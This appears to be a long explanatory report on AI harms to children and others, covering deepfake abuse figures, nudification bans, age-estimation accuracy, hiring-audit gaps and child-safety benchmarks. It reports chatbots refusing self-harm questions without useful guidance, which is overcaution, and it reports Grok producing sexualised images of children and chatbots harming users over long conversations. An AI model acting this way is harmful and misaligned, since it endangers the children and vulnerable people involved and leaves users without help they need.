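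NCMEC's figure is much harder to interpret. US companies must report to NCMEC any suspected abuse material they find on their services. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the AI-related reports for 2025 came from Amazon, which had found the material in data gathered to train AI. Many of those files would have been copies of older photographs, so the reports don't show that people used AI to make a million new images. Amazon also said it had set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little, which produced false alarms.

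A report can contain several files, several companies can report the same file, and one child's image can circulate for decades, so dividing NCMEC's million reports by a fixed number won't give a count of victims. The reports can also miss victims, because a fake nude that never leaves a private chat may go unreported.

### What pupils say in surveys

Surveys can reach victims who never reported anything. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US research and advocacy group, found that 15 per cent of American high-school students knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school in the past school year. This figure counts students who knew of a deepfake, not victims, so if one girl in a school of 1,000 is targeted and everybody hears about it, all 1,000 pupils could answer yes.

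Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in late 2024. About one in eight knew someone who had been targeted as a minor, and 6 per cent said it had happened to them. That 6 per cent is only about 70 people, and some may have been thinking of a different kind of fake image.

A larger study by UNICEF and its partners, published in February 2026, estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. In some of those countries the rate was one child in 25. These estimates also depend on children knowing about the images and being willing to disclose them. Still, separate surveys put the share of victims at a few per cent in several countries, which suggests that cases like Almendralejo are not rare.

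### Training data and refusals

A developer can remove child abuse images before training a model. In 2023 a Stanford researcher found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images through links in a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The dataset's creators withdrew it and released a cleaned version the following year. Removing the images stops new models from learning from those files and spares the children in them from having the images copied again, but it doesn't change models that people have already downloaded. There is little direct evidence on how much removal reduces harmful output, partly because testing a model for child abuse images can be illegal.

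The evidence for refusing requests is better. When Reuters gave the same or very similar requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three declined. Companies can therefore build general-purpose systems that refuse much more often than Grok did. The requests concerned adults, and one set of tests can't show that the other systems always refuse. But refusal has a great advantage for a child who never uses the system, because it works before an image exists.

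### Banning and delisting the tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images of real people. Providers of image tools must build in safeguards, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026). The maximum fine is the same as for the Act's ban on exploiting people's age.

*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that researchers at the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites still online in the EU on the day the ban took effect. The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. It is too soon to judge the ban after one day, but the finding supports Vergnolle's doubt that new prohibitions help much without enforcement.

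App stores can act faster because they control what they list. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, found 55 nudification apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. The two companies removed dozens of them, but only after outsiders complained. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* describes the stores as often the main route to these apps, and the Commission has asked Google and Apple what they do to stop people, including minors, from downloading them. Nobody seems to have measured whether users give up after an app is removed or move to a website.

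### Removal within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The maximum prison sentence is three years if the victim is a minor and two if the victim is an adult. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

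The UK now also has a 48-hour rule, while the EU sets no fixed deadline, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). The paper, a study of sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, criticises EU law for applying only after the harm is done and for relying on victims to find and report the images. A deadline doesn't solve either problem. In a school, 48 hours is long enough for everyone to see a picture, and removing a post doesn't delete the copies on pupils' phones.

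A removal deadline should still help with images that stay up for weeks. CCDH found that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in its Grok sample were still accessible on X in mid-January, before the American deadline took effect. Repeating that check now would be a fair test of the law, but no one appears to have published comparable figures.

### What schools can do

A school may be the first to hear about images that no platform has detected. In November 2023, Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania received an anonymous tip about fake nudes of pupils, but the police did not learn of the images until mid-2024. A clear rule to call the police would have been easy for the school to adopt and might have limited the number of victims.

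Two boys admitted making the images. In March 2026 a judge gave them probation and 60 hours of community service each and ordered them to pay restitution, according to WHYY's *Pa. teens get probation after using AI to create fake nudes*. The victims told the court that they had anxiety attacks, had trouble concentrating on schoolwork and feared the pictures would resurface, Fortune (2026) reported. Those effects began when classmates saw the images, so punishing the boys more than two years later could do little to undo them.

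The Center for Democracy and Technology's survey suggests that schools concentrate on punishing the pupils responsible and seldom help victims get images taken down. NCMEC runs a free service for this called Take It Down. It creates a digital fingerprint of an image on the child's device, which participating platforms can use to look for copies, so the child doesn't have to send the picture to anyone.

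## What happens when software has to guess someone's age?

Limits such as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s work only if a company knows how old its users are. Lawmakers have therefore turned to age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age or age band. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. The UK began enforcing a similar requirement in July, and in December Australia set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts.

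Age-checking software makes mistakes. A child mistaken for an adult loses the protection the check was meant to provide, while an adult mistaken for a child has to prove their age or go without the service. The UK also plans to use software to estimate the ages of asylum seekers who say they are under 18 from their faces, and a mistake there could place a child among adult strangers.

### Four ways to check an age

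The cheapest method is self-declaration, in which users type in a birth date. It excludes nobody, but a child can get past it by entering an earlier birth year. In January 2025 Ofcom ruled that self-declaration can't count as "highly effective" under the UK's Online Safety Act (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining facial age estimation*).

In a document check, the user submits a photograph of a passport or driving licence, and usually a selfie to match against it. This is the most accurate method if the document is genuine and belongs to the user. The service or a contractor also learns who the user is.

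Face estimation predicts an age from a picture without trying to identify the person. The software finds the face, checks that it belongs to a living person in front of the camera, and passes the image to a neural network trained on faces of known age. The service then compares the estimate with a threshold. The check for a living person can fail, as it did in July 2025, when British users got past Discord's face check by showing it a character from the video game *Death Stranding*.

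Behaviour-based prediction uses data a service already has, such as how old an account is, when its owner is active and what they talk about. It can run on every account without asking users to provide anything, but new accounts provide little data.

Companies often combine these methods by checking behaviour first, scanning faces for doubtful accounts, and requesting documents from people who dispute the result.

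### How accurate are face estimates?

NIST, the US agency that tests face recognition, also tests age estimation. Its usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates are too high or too low. On one set of visa photographs, the lowest average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 a decade later, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), which NIST has kept updating.

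By August 2025 the report covered 33 algorithms. For people aged 18 to 24, the lowest mean error was 1.9 years on police mugshots, which have standard lighting and poses, and 2.4 years on webcam pictures from US border crossings. The highest was 10.5 years, on visa photographs.

A mean error doesn't show how many children get through, because guessing 17 counts as a two-year error whether the person is 15 or 19. NIST therefore also measures how often the software passes people who are under age. Where the legal limit is 18, services commonly pass only people the software estimates to be at least 25 and ask everyone else for stronger proof. The latest Yoti algorithm in the report put 1 per cent of 14-year-olds and 7 per cent of 17-year-olds at 25 or over.

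Girls passed the age check more often than boys. Thirty of the 33 algorithms were more likely to estimate that girls aged 14 to 17 were 25 or over than to make the same mistake with boys of that age. The same Yoti algorithm made this mistake with 5.6 per cent of girls and 0.8 per cent of boys.

The estimates also vary with region of birth, which NIST uses as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. The table shows the share of 17-year-olds whom three of the algorithms estimated to be 25 or older.

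| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 8% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Innovatrics, later version | 17% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Dermalog, later version | 11% | 31% | 7% | 6% |

Some of these figures have margins of error of up to five percentage points, but the largest gaps are much bigger than that. Cognitec's and Innovatrics's algorithms passed far more East African girls, while Dermalog's passed far more Eastern European ones. Buyers therefore can't assume that every product errs most often on the same groups of children.

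Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026, mean errors and demographic gaps had both fallen among the latest algorithms tested. Dermalog's next version had the lowest false pass rate, 1.7 per cent, in one of the tests with a pass mark of 25. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February, an algorithm from the American company ROC had the lowest mean error yet for South Asian women and girls, 2.5 years.

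### Why a limit of 16 is so hard to enforce

Suppose a law sets a minimum age of 16, and a face estimator's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2.5 years. Then:

chance of passing = Φ((real age − pass mark) ÷ 2.5)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a 14-year-old and a pass mark of 16, the value is (14 − 16) ÷ 2.5 = −0.8, and about 21 per cent of the curve lies below it.

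| Real age | Pass with a mark of 16 | Pass with a mark of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 21% | 2% |
| 15 | 34% | 5% |
| 16 | 50% | 12% |
| 18 | 79% | 34% |
| 21 | 98% | 79% |
| 25 | Over 99% | 99% |

Raising the pass mark makes the software stop more children who are too young for an account, but also refuse more people who are entitled to one. With a pass mark of 16, it lets in 21 per cent of 14-year-olds and refuses 21 per cent of 18-year-olds. With a pass mark of 19, it stops nearly all the 14-year-olds but refuses 66 per cent of the 18-year-olds.

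The example assumes software that is more accurate than most. Its errors average 2.0 years, and only the best algorithms in NIST's tests come close to that, mostly on good photographs. *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, puts the error of even the top systems at around 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18.

Real data show the same trade-off. Rijo reports that raising the pass mark from 25 to 31 cut one company's false passes from 2.9 to 0.3 per cent but increased the share of adults it wrongly challenged from 8 to 20 per cent. That may be tolerable for an 18+ website, since most adults are well over 25 and the rest can show a document. A social network with a limit of 16 can't use such a wide margin without challenging most of its youngest legitimate users, many of whom have no document to show. Ofcom has acknowledged that far fewer methods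 can distinguish a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old than can distinguish a child from an adult.

### Australia's under-16 ban

Australia set its limit at this difficult age. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts, or risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million. CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* reports that children and parents face no penalties.

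Platforms restricted access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts in Australia in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, an announcement by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. By March they had removed over 310,000 more, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact*.

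Survey data suggest a much smaller change. eSafety is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, and found that the share of under-16s with a social media account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4 per cent to 42.1 per cent, by March. Both results can be right, because one child may have had accounts on several platforms, some of the accounts were probably dormant, and a child who loses an account can open another. The survey is the better guide to whether the ban keeps children off social media, but it covers only the first three months, and some children may not admit to having an account.

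Some children passed the checks by trying repeatedly. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* lists allowing this among platforms' poor practices, as well as inviting children who had already declared themselves under 16 to take an age check. FBC News reported that the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said one platform had allowed users an average of 24 attempts a day at its face check but had reversed the practice.

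Allowing retries makes a child more likely to pass, because age estimates vary from one photograph to the next. If a 14-year-old has a 21 per cent chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once is about 70 per cent after five attempts and over 99 per cent after 24. Real attempts aren't independent, since a child who looks young will look young every time. But when NIST ran algorithms on a decade of one man's daily self-portraits, even the most consistent algorithm's estimates had a day-to-day standard deviation of more than two years. Limiting users to one or two attempts would be an easy improvement.

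It is harder to tell how many adults the platforms have wrongly blocked. The 4.7 million figure counts accounts that platforms identified as belonging to under-16s, so it includes those of any adults they misjudged. An adult who opened an account in 2010 is unlikely to have much trouble, because the platform can see how old the account is. An 18-year-old with a new account and a young face is at much greater risk of being wrongly blocked.

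In March 2026, eSafety (2026) reported that a substantial proportion of under-16s were keeping their accounts, creating new ones or passing the age checks. It opened investigations into the five platforms and aimed to decide by mid-year whether to take enforcement action. According to Inman Grant, companies have since tightened their checks and restricted more suspected underage accounts.

### Roblox and ChatGPT

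Roblox, a gaming platform popular with young children, estimates users' ages from their faces to decide who may chat with whom. Users who want to chat must take a video selfie or show a document, and Roblox then places them in one of six age groups: under 9, 9 to 12, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, 18 to 20, or 21 and over. They can chat with their own group and similar ones, but under-9s also need a parent's permission. Roblox introduced the requirement in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands, then extended it worldwide in January 2026.

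Sorting people into narrow age groups is harder than checking whether they are above or below a single age. Roblox says its estimates for users under 25 are typically within one or two years of the real age. If the errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 years, about a third of people aged exactly 14 and a half would be placed outside the 13-to-15 group. Most of those misplaced would be put in a neighbouring group, which limits the harm.

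Roblox's age checks can also endanger children by guessing too high or too low. A ten-year-old classed as an adult can no longer chat with other ten-year-olds and may end up talking to adults. If the software classes an adult as 14, that person gains access to children while appearing to be a verified teenager. Within days of the launch, Wired reported that the software had classed adults as teenagers and children as adults, and that sellers were offering age-checked accounts on eBay for a few dollars. Roblox acknowledged that some parents had taken the check on a child's behalf, which left the child classed as 21 or over. The reports don't establish how often these failures happened.

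In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour. Its model uses how long an account has existed, when the user is usually active, how their use changes over time and the age they gave. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, or if the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its restrictions for minors. An adult can lift them by taking a selfie through Persona, an outside company.

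It is sensible to apply the restrictions when the system is unsure of someone's age, because an adult restricted by mistake can correct the error in minutes, while a child mistaken for an adult has no reason to report it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the system had at one stage classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. That is far better than relying on typed birth dates, but it would still leave those minors without the protections.

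Even a fairly accurate age predictor inconveniences many adults, because most users are adults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 users are minors, and that the predictor correctly flags 88 per cent of minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of adults. It flags 8.8 minors and 4.5 adults per 100 users, so about a third of the people it restricts are adults.

### Privacy and people without documents

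Every age check meant for children also applies to adults, who must give up some privacy to prove their age. The worst outcome is that the proof they submit leaks. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed a contractor's customer service records and may have exposed photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users. Users had sent many of these photos to appeal a decision about their age.

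Face estimation carries less risk of this kind because the software doesn't need to keep the picture. But users have to trust the company to delete it, and anyone who fails the scan usually has to show a document. Behaviour-based prediction needs no documents, but the company has to analyse the habits of everyone who uses the service.

Document checks also exclude people who have no identity documents. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people lack official proof of identity. In richer countries, those most likely to be affected include homeless people, recent migrants, and older people who have let their passport and driving licence expire. Many 16-year-olds have no photo identification either. Australia's law addresses this by prohibiting platforms from making government identification the only way to prove age.

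Whether an age check does more good than harm depends on what it restricts. The case for checks is fairly strong for pornography, where a wide margin stops most children and a refused adult loses little. It is weaker for ordinary social media. The Australian survey suggests that about four in five of the children who would have had an account still have one, and 16- and 17-year-olds bear much of the risk of wrongful refusal. A platform could get some of the benefit without checking everyone, for example by turning off autoplay and suggestions of unknown adults by default and asking for proof of age only from people who want those features.

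### Age estimates for asylum seekers

An asylum seeker who can't prove their age to the British government may lose the protections it owes a child, which is a more serious loss than the service someone loses when they can't prove their age to a website.

When a person without papers claims to be under 18 and an immigration officer doubts it, current policy is to treat them as an adult only if two officers independently think that their appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest someone "significantly over 18". Otherwise, officials treat them as a child and refer them to a local authority for a fuller assessment. According to *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026), a young person whom officers judge to be an adult goes into adult accommodation, may face detention, and loses the right to have a responsible adult at the asylum interview. They can't appeal the decision and can challenge it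 only through judicial review.

Officers already mistake some children for adults. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, interviewed a boy from central Africa, whom it calls Jean. He said he was 16, but officials told him he was 26 and sent him to live with hundreds of adults. In the second half of 2025, officers assessed 1,885 people as adults, and 17 per cent of them later turned out to be children, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. A little more than half of the 1,885 had a full assessment, and as many as a third of that group could have been children.

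The Home Office argues that a face estimate would give officers a fast, non-intrusive second opinion. It dropped plans for X-rays and scans, which would have been slower and more expensive. It also says officers would still make every decision, and wouldn't use the software if they were already satisfied that someone was a child. The department is also worried about wrongly classing adults as children. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, notes that an adult classed this way could endanger the children placed with them.

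People estimating a stranger's age from a passport-style photograph are typically wrong by about eight years, while leading algorithms are wrong by less than three, according to Loughborough University's *UK Home Office to use AI age estimation on asylum seekers*. Those figures cover all ages and don't measure how accurately trained officers judge teenagers in person. Still, software that put Jean at 19 would have been wrong by three years instead of ten, and an officer would have had trouble calling 19 "significantly over 18".

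The strongest evidence against the plan comes from the Home Office's own tests. Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch investigative group, obtained an internal report from April 2025 that compared seven algorithms on 2.5 million images. The best supplier's software estimated that the average 17-year-old was over 18. Its mean error for girls from sub-Saharan Africa was 4.6 years, enough for a 14-year-old to be classed as an adult. In 2025, officials questioned the ages of more people from that region than from any other.

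Most of those images were visa and residence permit photographs. Only about 500 people in the test had pictures from their first encounter with officials, which is when officers would use the software. The quality of those pictures was "routinely worse". The report suggested that exhaustion or trauma might make people look older, but it couldn't separate that effect from the effect of the poor photographs.

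Lighthouse Reports then analysed NIST's April 2026 results for Cognitec, the German company that won the contract. On border photographs, its software estimated that more than two thirds of 16-year-olds were 18 or over. Unbiased errors would put fewer than half of them there, so the software must have overestimated the typical 16-year-old's age by more than two years. On better photographs from immigration offices, it still put over a third of 16-year-olds at 18 or over.

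A higher pass mark would protect many of these children, but it would also widen one measure of inequality. With a pass mark of 18, Cognitec's software was more than twice as likely to class a 16-year-old from West Africa as an adult as it was one from Eastern Europe. With a pass mark of 24, it was more than ten times as likely. The shape of the bell curve explains this increase. If the software judges one group of 16-year-olds correctly on average and another two years too old, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years for both, the second group is about 2.4 times as likely to be classed as adults at a pass mark of 18 and about 12 times as likely at 24.

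| Pass mark | Correctly judged group classed as adults | Group judged two years too old | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 21% | 50% | 2.4 |
| 24 | 0.07% | 0.8% | 12 |

The ratio rises, but the second group is far better off because its risk falls from one in two to less than one in 100. The ratio alone is therefore a poor reason to reject a high pass mark. A better reason is that the software would also class most 20-year-olds as children, which makes it much less useful for catching adults who lie about their age.

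Cognitec replied that all the algorithms NIST tests show demographic bias, that its own algorithm's bias is low for its level of accuracy, and that it is diversifying its training data. The Home Office replied that the software "does not replace or overrule human judgement" and that it would treat people as children when uncertain. In Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch says this does little to reassure her, because people tend to trust a computer's answer over their own judgement. Officers under pressure to process a boatload of new arrivals might be especially likely to do so.

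Critics disagree about what the government should do next. Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on it to scrap the plan. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of charities, warned of new risks to children unless the government adopts robust safeguards, EIN reported. One safeguard would be a one-way rule: officers could use a low estimate as a reason to treat someone as a child, but could never use a high one as a reason to treat them as an adult. This would help people like Jean and remove most of the danger from overestimates, though it wouldn't help identify adults posing as children.

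The software is not yet in operational use. In July 2025 ministers hoped to introduce it by 2026, according to EIN's *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age*. The Home Office now plans to test it throughout 2026 and start using it at the border in 2027. It has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to review the trials. In October the legal campaign group Foxglove said on its page *Email Shabana Mahmood* that the Home Secretary was refusing to publish the plan's impact assessments.

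Accuracy tests on stored photographs can't show whether the software improves officers' decisions. To find out, the Home Office could ask officers to record a decision before and after seeing the estimate, then compare both with the local authority's later finding. That finding isn't always right either, but the comparison would show whether the estimate tends to correct officers' mistakes or to make officers more confident in them.

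## Would current audits and safety tests have caught these failures?

Current audits and safety tests would probably have missed most of these failures. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring software for bias, but the audits don't cover age. Many tests of chatbots for children grade the answer to a single message, whereas Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine exchanged messages with chatbots for months. But some failures would have been easy to catch. One applicant exposed iTutorGroup's alleged age rule by applying twice with different birth dates, and anyone could have found out what Grok did with photographs by asking it to edit one.

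### What New York City's hiring audits measure

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* prohibits employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Enforcement began in July 2023.

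The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares selection rates, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The city took these categories from the EEO-1, a federal workforce report that doesn't record age. A tool could therefore reject every applicant over 60 and still get a clean audit. iTutorGroup's software allegedly rejected women from age 55 and men from age 60, so an audit might have shown a slightly lower pass rate for women, but not the role of age.

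The law might not have required an audit of that rule. It covers only tools in which a computer at least partly determines which inputs matter and how much weight they get, so it leaves out a cut-off that a person typed in. It also leaves out software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply. It wouldn't cover age-targeted advertisements like those on Facebook, or Workday's Fetch feature when it suggests someone who hasn't applied for the job. An employer can also avoid the audit by giving the tool's score no more weight than any other factor.

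For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity if employers interview only the top few. Suppose 50 of 100 older applicants and 50 of 100 younger ones score above the median, but the 20 who score highest and get interviews are 16 younger people and 4 older ones. The ratio of older to younger applicants is 1.00 above the median but 0.25 among those interviewed.

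The city's guidance says the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad audit result, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

### Missing data and weak enforcement

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their tools, so this low figure doesn't prove widespread lawbreaking.

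Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent reported at least one ratio below four-fifths, and 83 per cent were missing data on the race or sex of some applicants. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few real records, and some used randomly generated scores, which will rarely show bias even if the tool is biased against real people.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about AI hiring tools never reached the department responsible. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

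According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, carries out these audits for employers.) The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* has since ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

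Better enforcement of Local Law 144 would produce no figures on age. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws also cover age, disability and pregnancy. Those laws would also have to specify several age bands, since treating everyone over 40 as one group can hide harm to people over 55.

### How to audit for age when nobody recorded it

Employers often don't have applicants' ages, and neither do the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*. An auditor can ask applicants their ages, estimate them from career dates, or submit test applications.

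**Asking applicants.** An employer can request ages on a voluntary form that recruiters never see. Some applicants will leave it blank, and an older person who fears discrimination has a good reason to. Gerchick and colleagues show how to calculate the worst and best cases for a group:

lowest pass rate = known passes ÷ (known applicants + applicants of unknown group)

highest pass rate = (known passes + applicants of unknown group) ÷ (known applicants + applicants of unknown group)

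Suppose 200 applicants say they are 55 or over and 60 of them pass, a rate of 30 per cent, while younger applicants pass at 40 per cent. The ratio of the two rates is 0.75. If another 100 people didn't give an age, the older group's true rate could be anywhere from 20 to 53 per cent. Assuming the younger group's rate stays at 40 per cent, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.33. The employer knows how many of the 100 passed, so the auditor can narrow this range. If 40 passed, the ratio is between about 0.58 and 1.04, and the auditor still can't tell whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

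An auditor can estimate applicants' ages from their graduation years by assuming that they graduated at 22. The estimate will be too low for anyone who studied later in life, and it cannot be made for applicants who leave dates off their CVs, as some older people do to hide their age. Random errors in these estimates usually make a disparity between age groups look smaller. If 30 per cent of applicants under 40 pass and 15 per cent of those over 55 do, the true ratio is 0.50. If a fifth of the applicants labelled as over 55 are really under 40, the older group's measured pass rate rises to 18 per cent and the ratio to 0.60.

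The mistakes may not be random, though. Software that favours recent graduation dates will treat a 57-year-old who graduated last year as young, and so will the auditor. The audit would measure the software's preference for recent dates quite well, but misstate the ages of some of the people the software affected. New York's rules don't allow audits to use any inferred data.

**Sending test applications** requires no employer records, because the tester invents the applicants. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built résumés from 186 real job descriptions. They made some candidates better by adding preferred qualifications and others worse by removing required ones. They also made equally qualified pairs that differed only in signals of race and sex. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger candidate in 96 per cent of unequal pairs. Checking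 this first is useful because a model that can't recognise a better candidate may treat old and young equally only by choosing at random.

Castleman and colleagues' method divides a candidate's attributes into relevant and irrelevant ones. A 30-year career is arguably both, but a tester could avoid this problem by using two résumés that list only the last ten years of work and differ only in birth date.

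Automated versions of this test can raise false alarms. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used language models to create 100 base candidates and add signals of traits including age. They then ranked the candidates with a text-matching model meant to resemble commercial products. No signal changed candidates' scores or places on the shortlist by more than the tolerance the team had set. Two ranking measures gave borderline warnings, but one of these was for the neutral version, which had no demographic signal.

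Even a reliable paired test shows only how software treats invented people at the settings tested. It could show that a tool penalises age, but not how many real applicants missed out on a job because of that penalty.

### What the child-safety benchmarks ask

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method. Two early benchmarks for child safety, both from 2025, mainly check whether a chatbot refuses. Shaun Khoo and colleagues wrote MinorBench by hand, drawing on interviews and chat logs from middle-school students, to test whether models decline requests for content unsuitable for children. Safe-Child-LLM uses 200 provocative prompts, adapted from general safety tests, for ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. It grades refusals from 0 to 5 and records whether the prompt got the model to comply. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both studies.

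Refusing to answer is often the wrong response to a child in trouble. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduced KIDBench, a benchmark for ages 7 to 11 that also grades whether an answer is understandable and supportive and directs the child to a suitable adult. In its results, 84 per cent of responses about self-harm refused without giving adequate guidance. A test that rewarded refusal alone could have passed many of those responses.

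KIDBench asks 13 models 500 questions, each in three versions. The first gives no sign that the user is a child. The second hints at it, for example by mentioning a school friend's drawing. The third includes an instruction telling the model that it is answering a child aged 7 to 11. Another model grades each answer from 1 to 5.

On KIDBench, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 with no hint that the user was a child. Hints raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and stating the age raised them by 1.67. With the age stated, every model scored above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98. The models could already answer children much better when the prompt made clear that the user was a child. KIDBench is therefore a fairly direct test of age-blind design, and its results support Snap's decision to make users' ages available to My AI after the *Washington Post*'s test.

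The low scores without hints are harder to interpret. KIDBench found that 88 per cent of those answers were pitched at the wrong level for a child, but an adult-level answer to an anonymous user isn't clearly a mistake. The grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, comes from the same company as the model that scored highest without hints. The three closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were small and cheap, so the scores may not apply to those companies' best systems.

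### Turning incidents into tests

A benchmark can miss dangers its designers didn't think of. Kong tried to avoid this in a 2026 framework by using incident reports. Kong took risk categories from guidelines by three organisations, including the American Psychological Association, and searched two incident databases for cases involving children. About 90 were relevant, and 13 of those described a person using AI in education. A language model then wrote five harmful requests for each of the 13, 65 in total, and Kong added 65 harmless ones.

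The three Llama Guard filters classified 67 to 72 per cent of the 130 requests correctly but missed about half of the harmful ones, which were mostly about cheating. Llama Guard's designers built it mainly to catch harms such as violence and sexual exploitation, so these misses probably reflect what they chose to cover more than how well the filter works. Kong tested only filters, so the results don't show how a chatbot would have replied.

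The method could still be useful, because a developer can add a test soon after a new kind of incident appears. A test based on the penny challenge, for example, could check whether a voice assistant suggests physical dares to a child. But Alexa read its answer from the web, so it might pass the test and later find a dangerous page. Developers would have to repeat the test regularly or control which pages the assistant can use.

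### Tests of long conversations

Several tests from 2026 use a model to play the child. KIDBench has 100 such scenarios. In one, a child hears older pupils use an unfamiliar phrase and asks innocent follow-up questions that gradually push the chatbot towards an unsuitable explanation. Answer quality fell by up to 0.96 points on a five-point scale during these conversations.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) compared models' results on single questions with their results in conversations. The two were correlated (0.73), but some models ranked differently. GLM-4-32B was sixth on single questions and first in conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. A company that chose a chatbot on single-question scores could therefore pick one that does much worse in conversations. On single questions, the models did worst on offline personal safety, where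 51 per cent of answers received negative scores.

KORA also simulates conversations with children of different ages. It gave Gemini poor marks, which Emma's parents cite in their lawsuit against Google. Poor marks prevent harm only if the company sees them in time and changes the product.

Tests that use simulated children resemble the cases in the lawsuits more closely than single-question tests do, but a simulated child hasn't grown attached to the chatbot over months and doesn't lie awake at 2 a.m. Researchers would need real transcripts to check whether the simulations are realistic, and the companies hold those transcripts.

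Whether a test catches a harm also depends on what its designers count as a failure. If Meta had tested its chatbot Big sis Billie against the internal rules that Reuters obtained, the chatbot might have passed despite inviting Thongbue Wongbandue to New York.

### Do model tests miss most harm to children?

Jiao and colleagues argue that model tests can't anticipate most of the reported ways in which children come to harm. Of the 1,331 incidents in their collection, coders attributed 59 per cent to how people deployed a system and only 15 per cent to a technical failure of the model. The researchers say a chatbot can pass every benchmark and still do serious harm when a company offers it as a companion to vulnerable children. They don't reject model tests, and several of them also created one, Safe-Child-LLM.

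The false gun alert in Baltimore County became dangerous because the school's principal didn't know that security staff had cancelled it. The alert about Emma went to a counsellor who had left. No test of either model would have found these faults, but a drill could have, if each school had sent a test alert and checked who received it and what they did next.

The numbers support the argument less strongly than the cases do. The coders assigned each incident only one failure code and agreed only moderately on which, so Jiao and colleagues call the results provisional. They also say their codes show association, not cause. An incident can therefore count as a deployment failure even if a better model would have prevented it.

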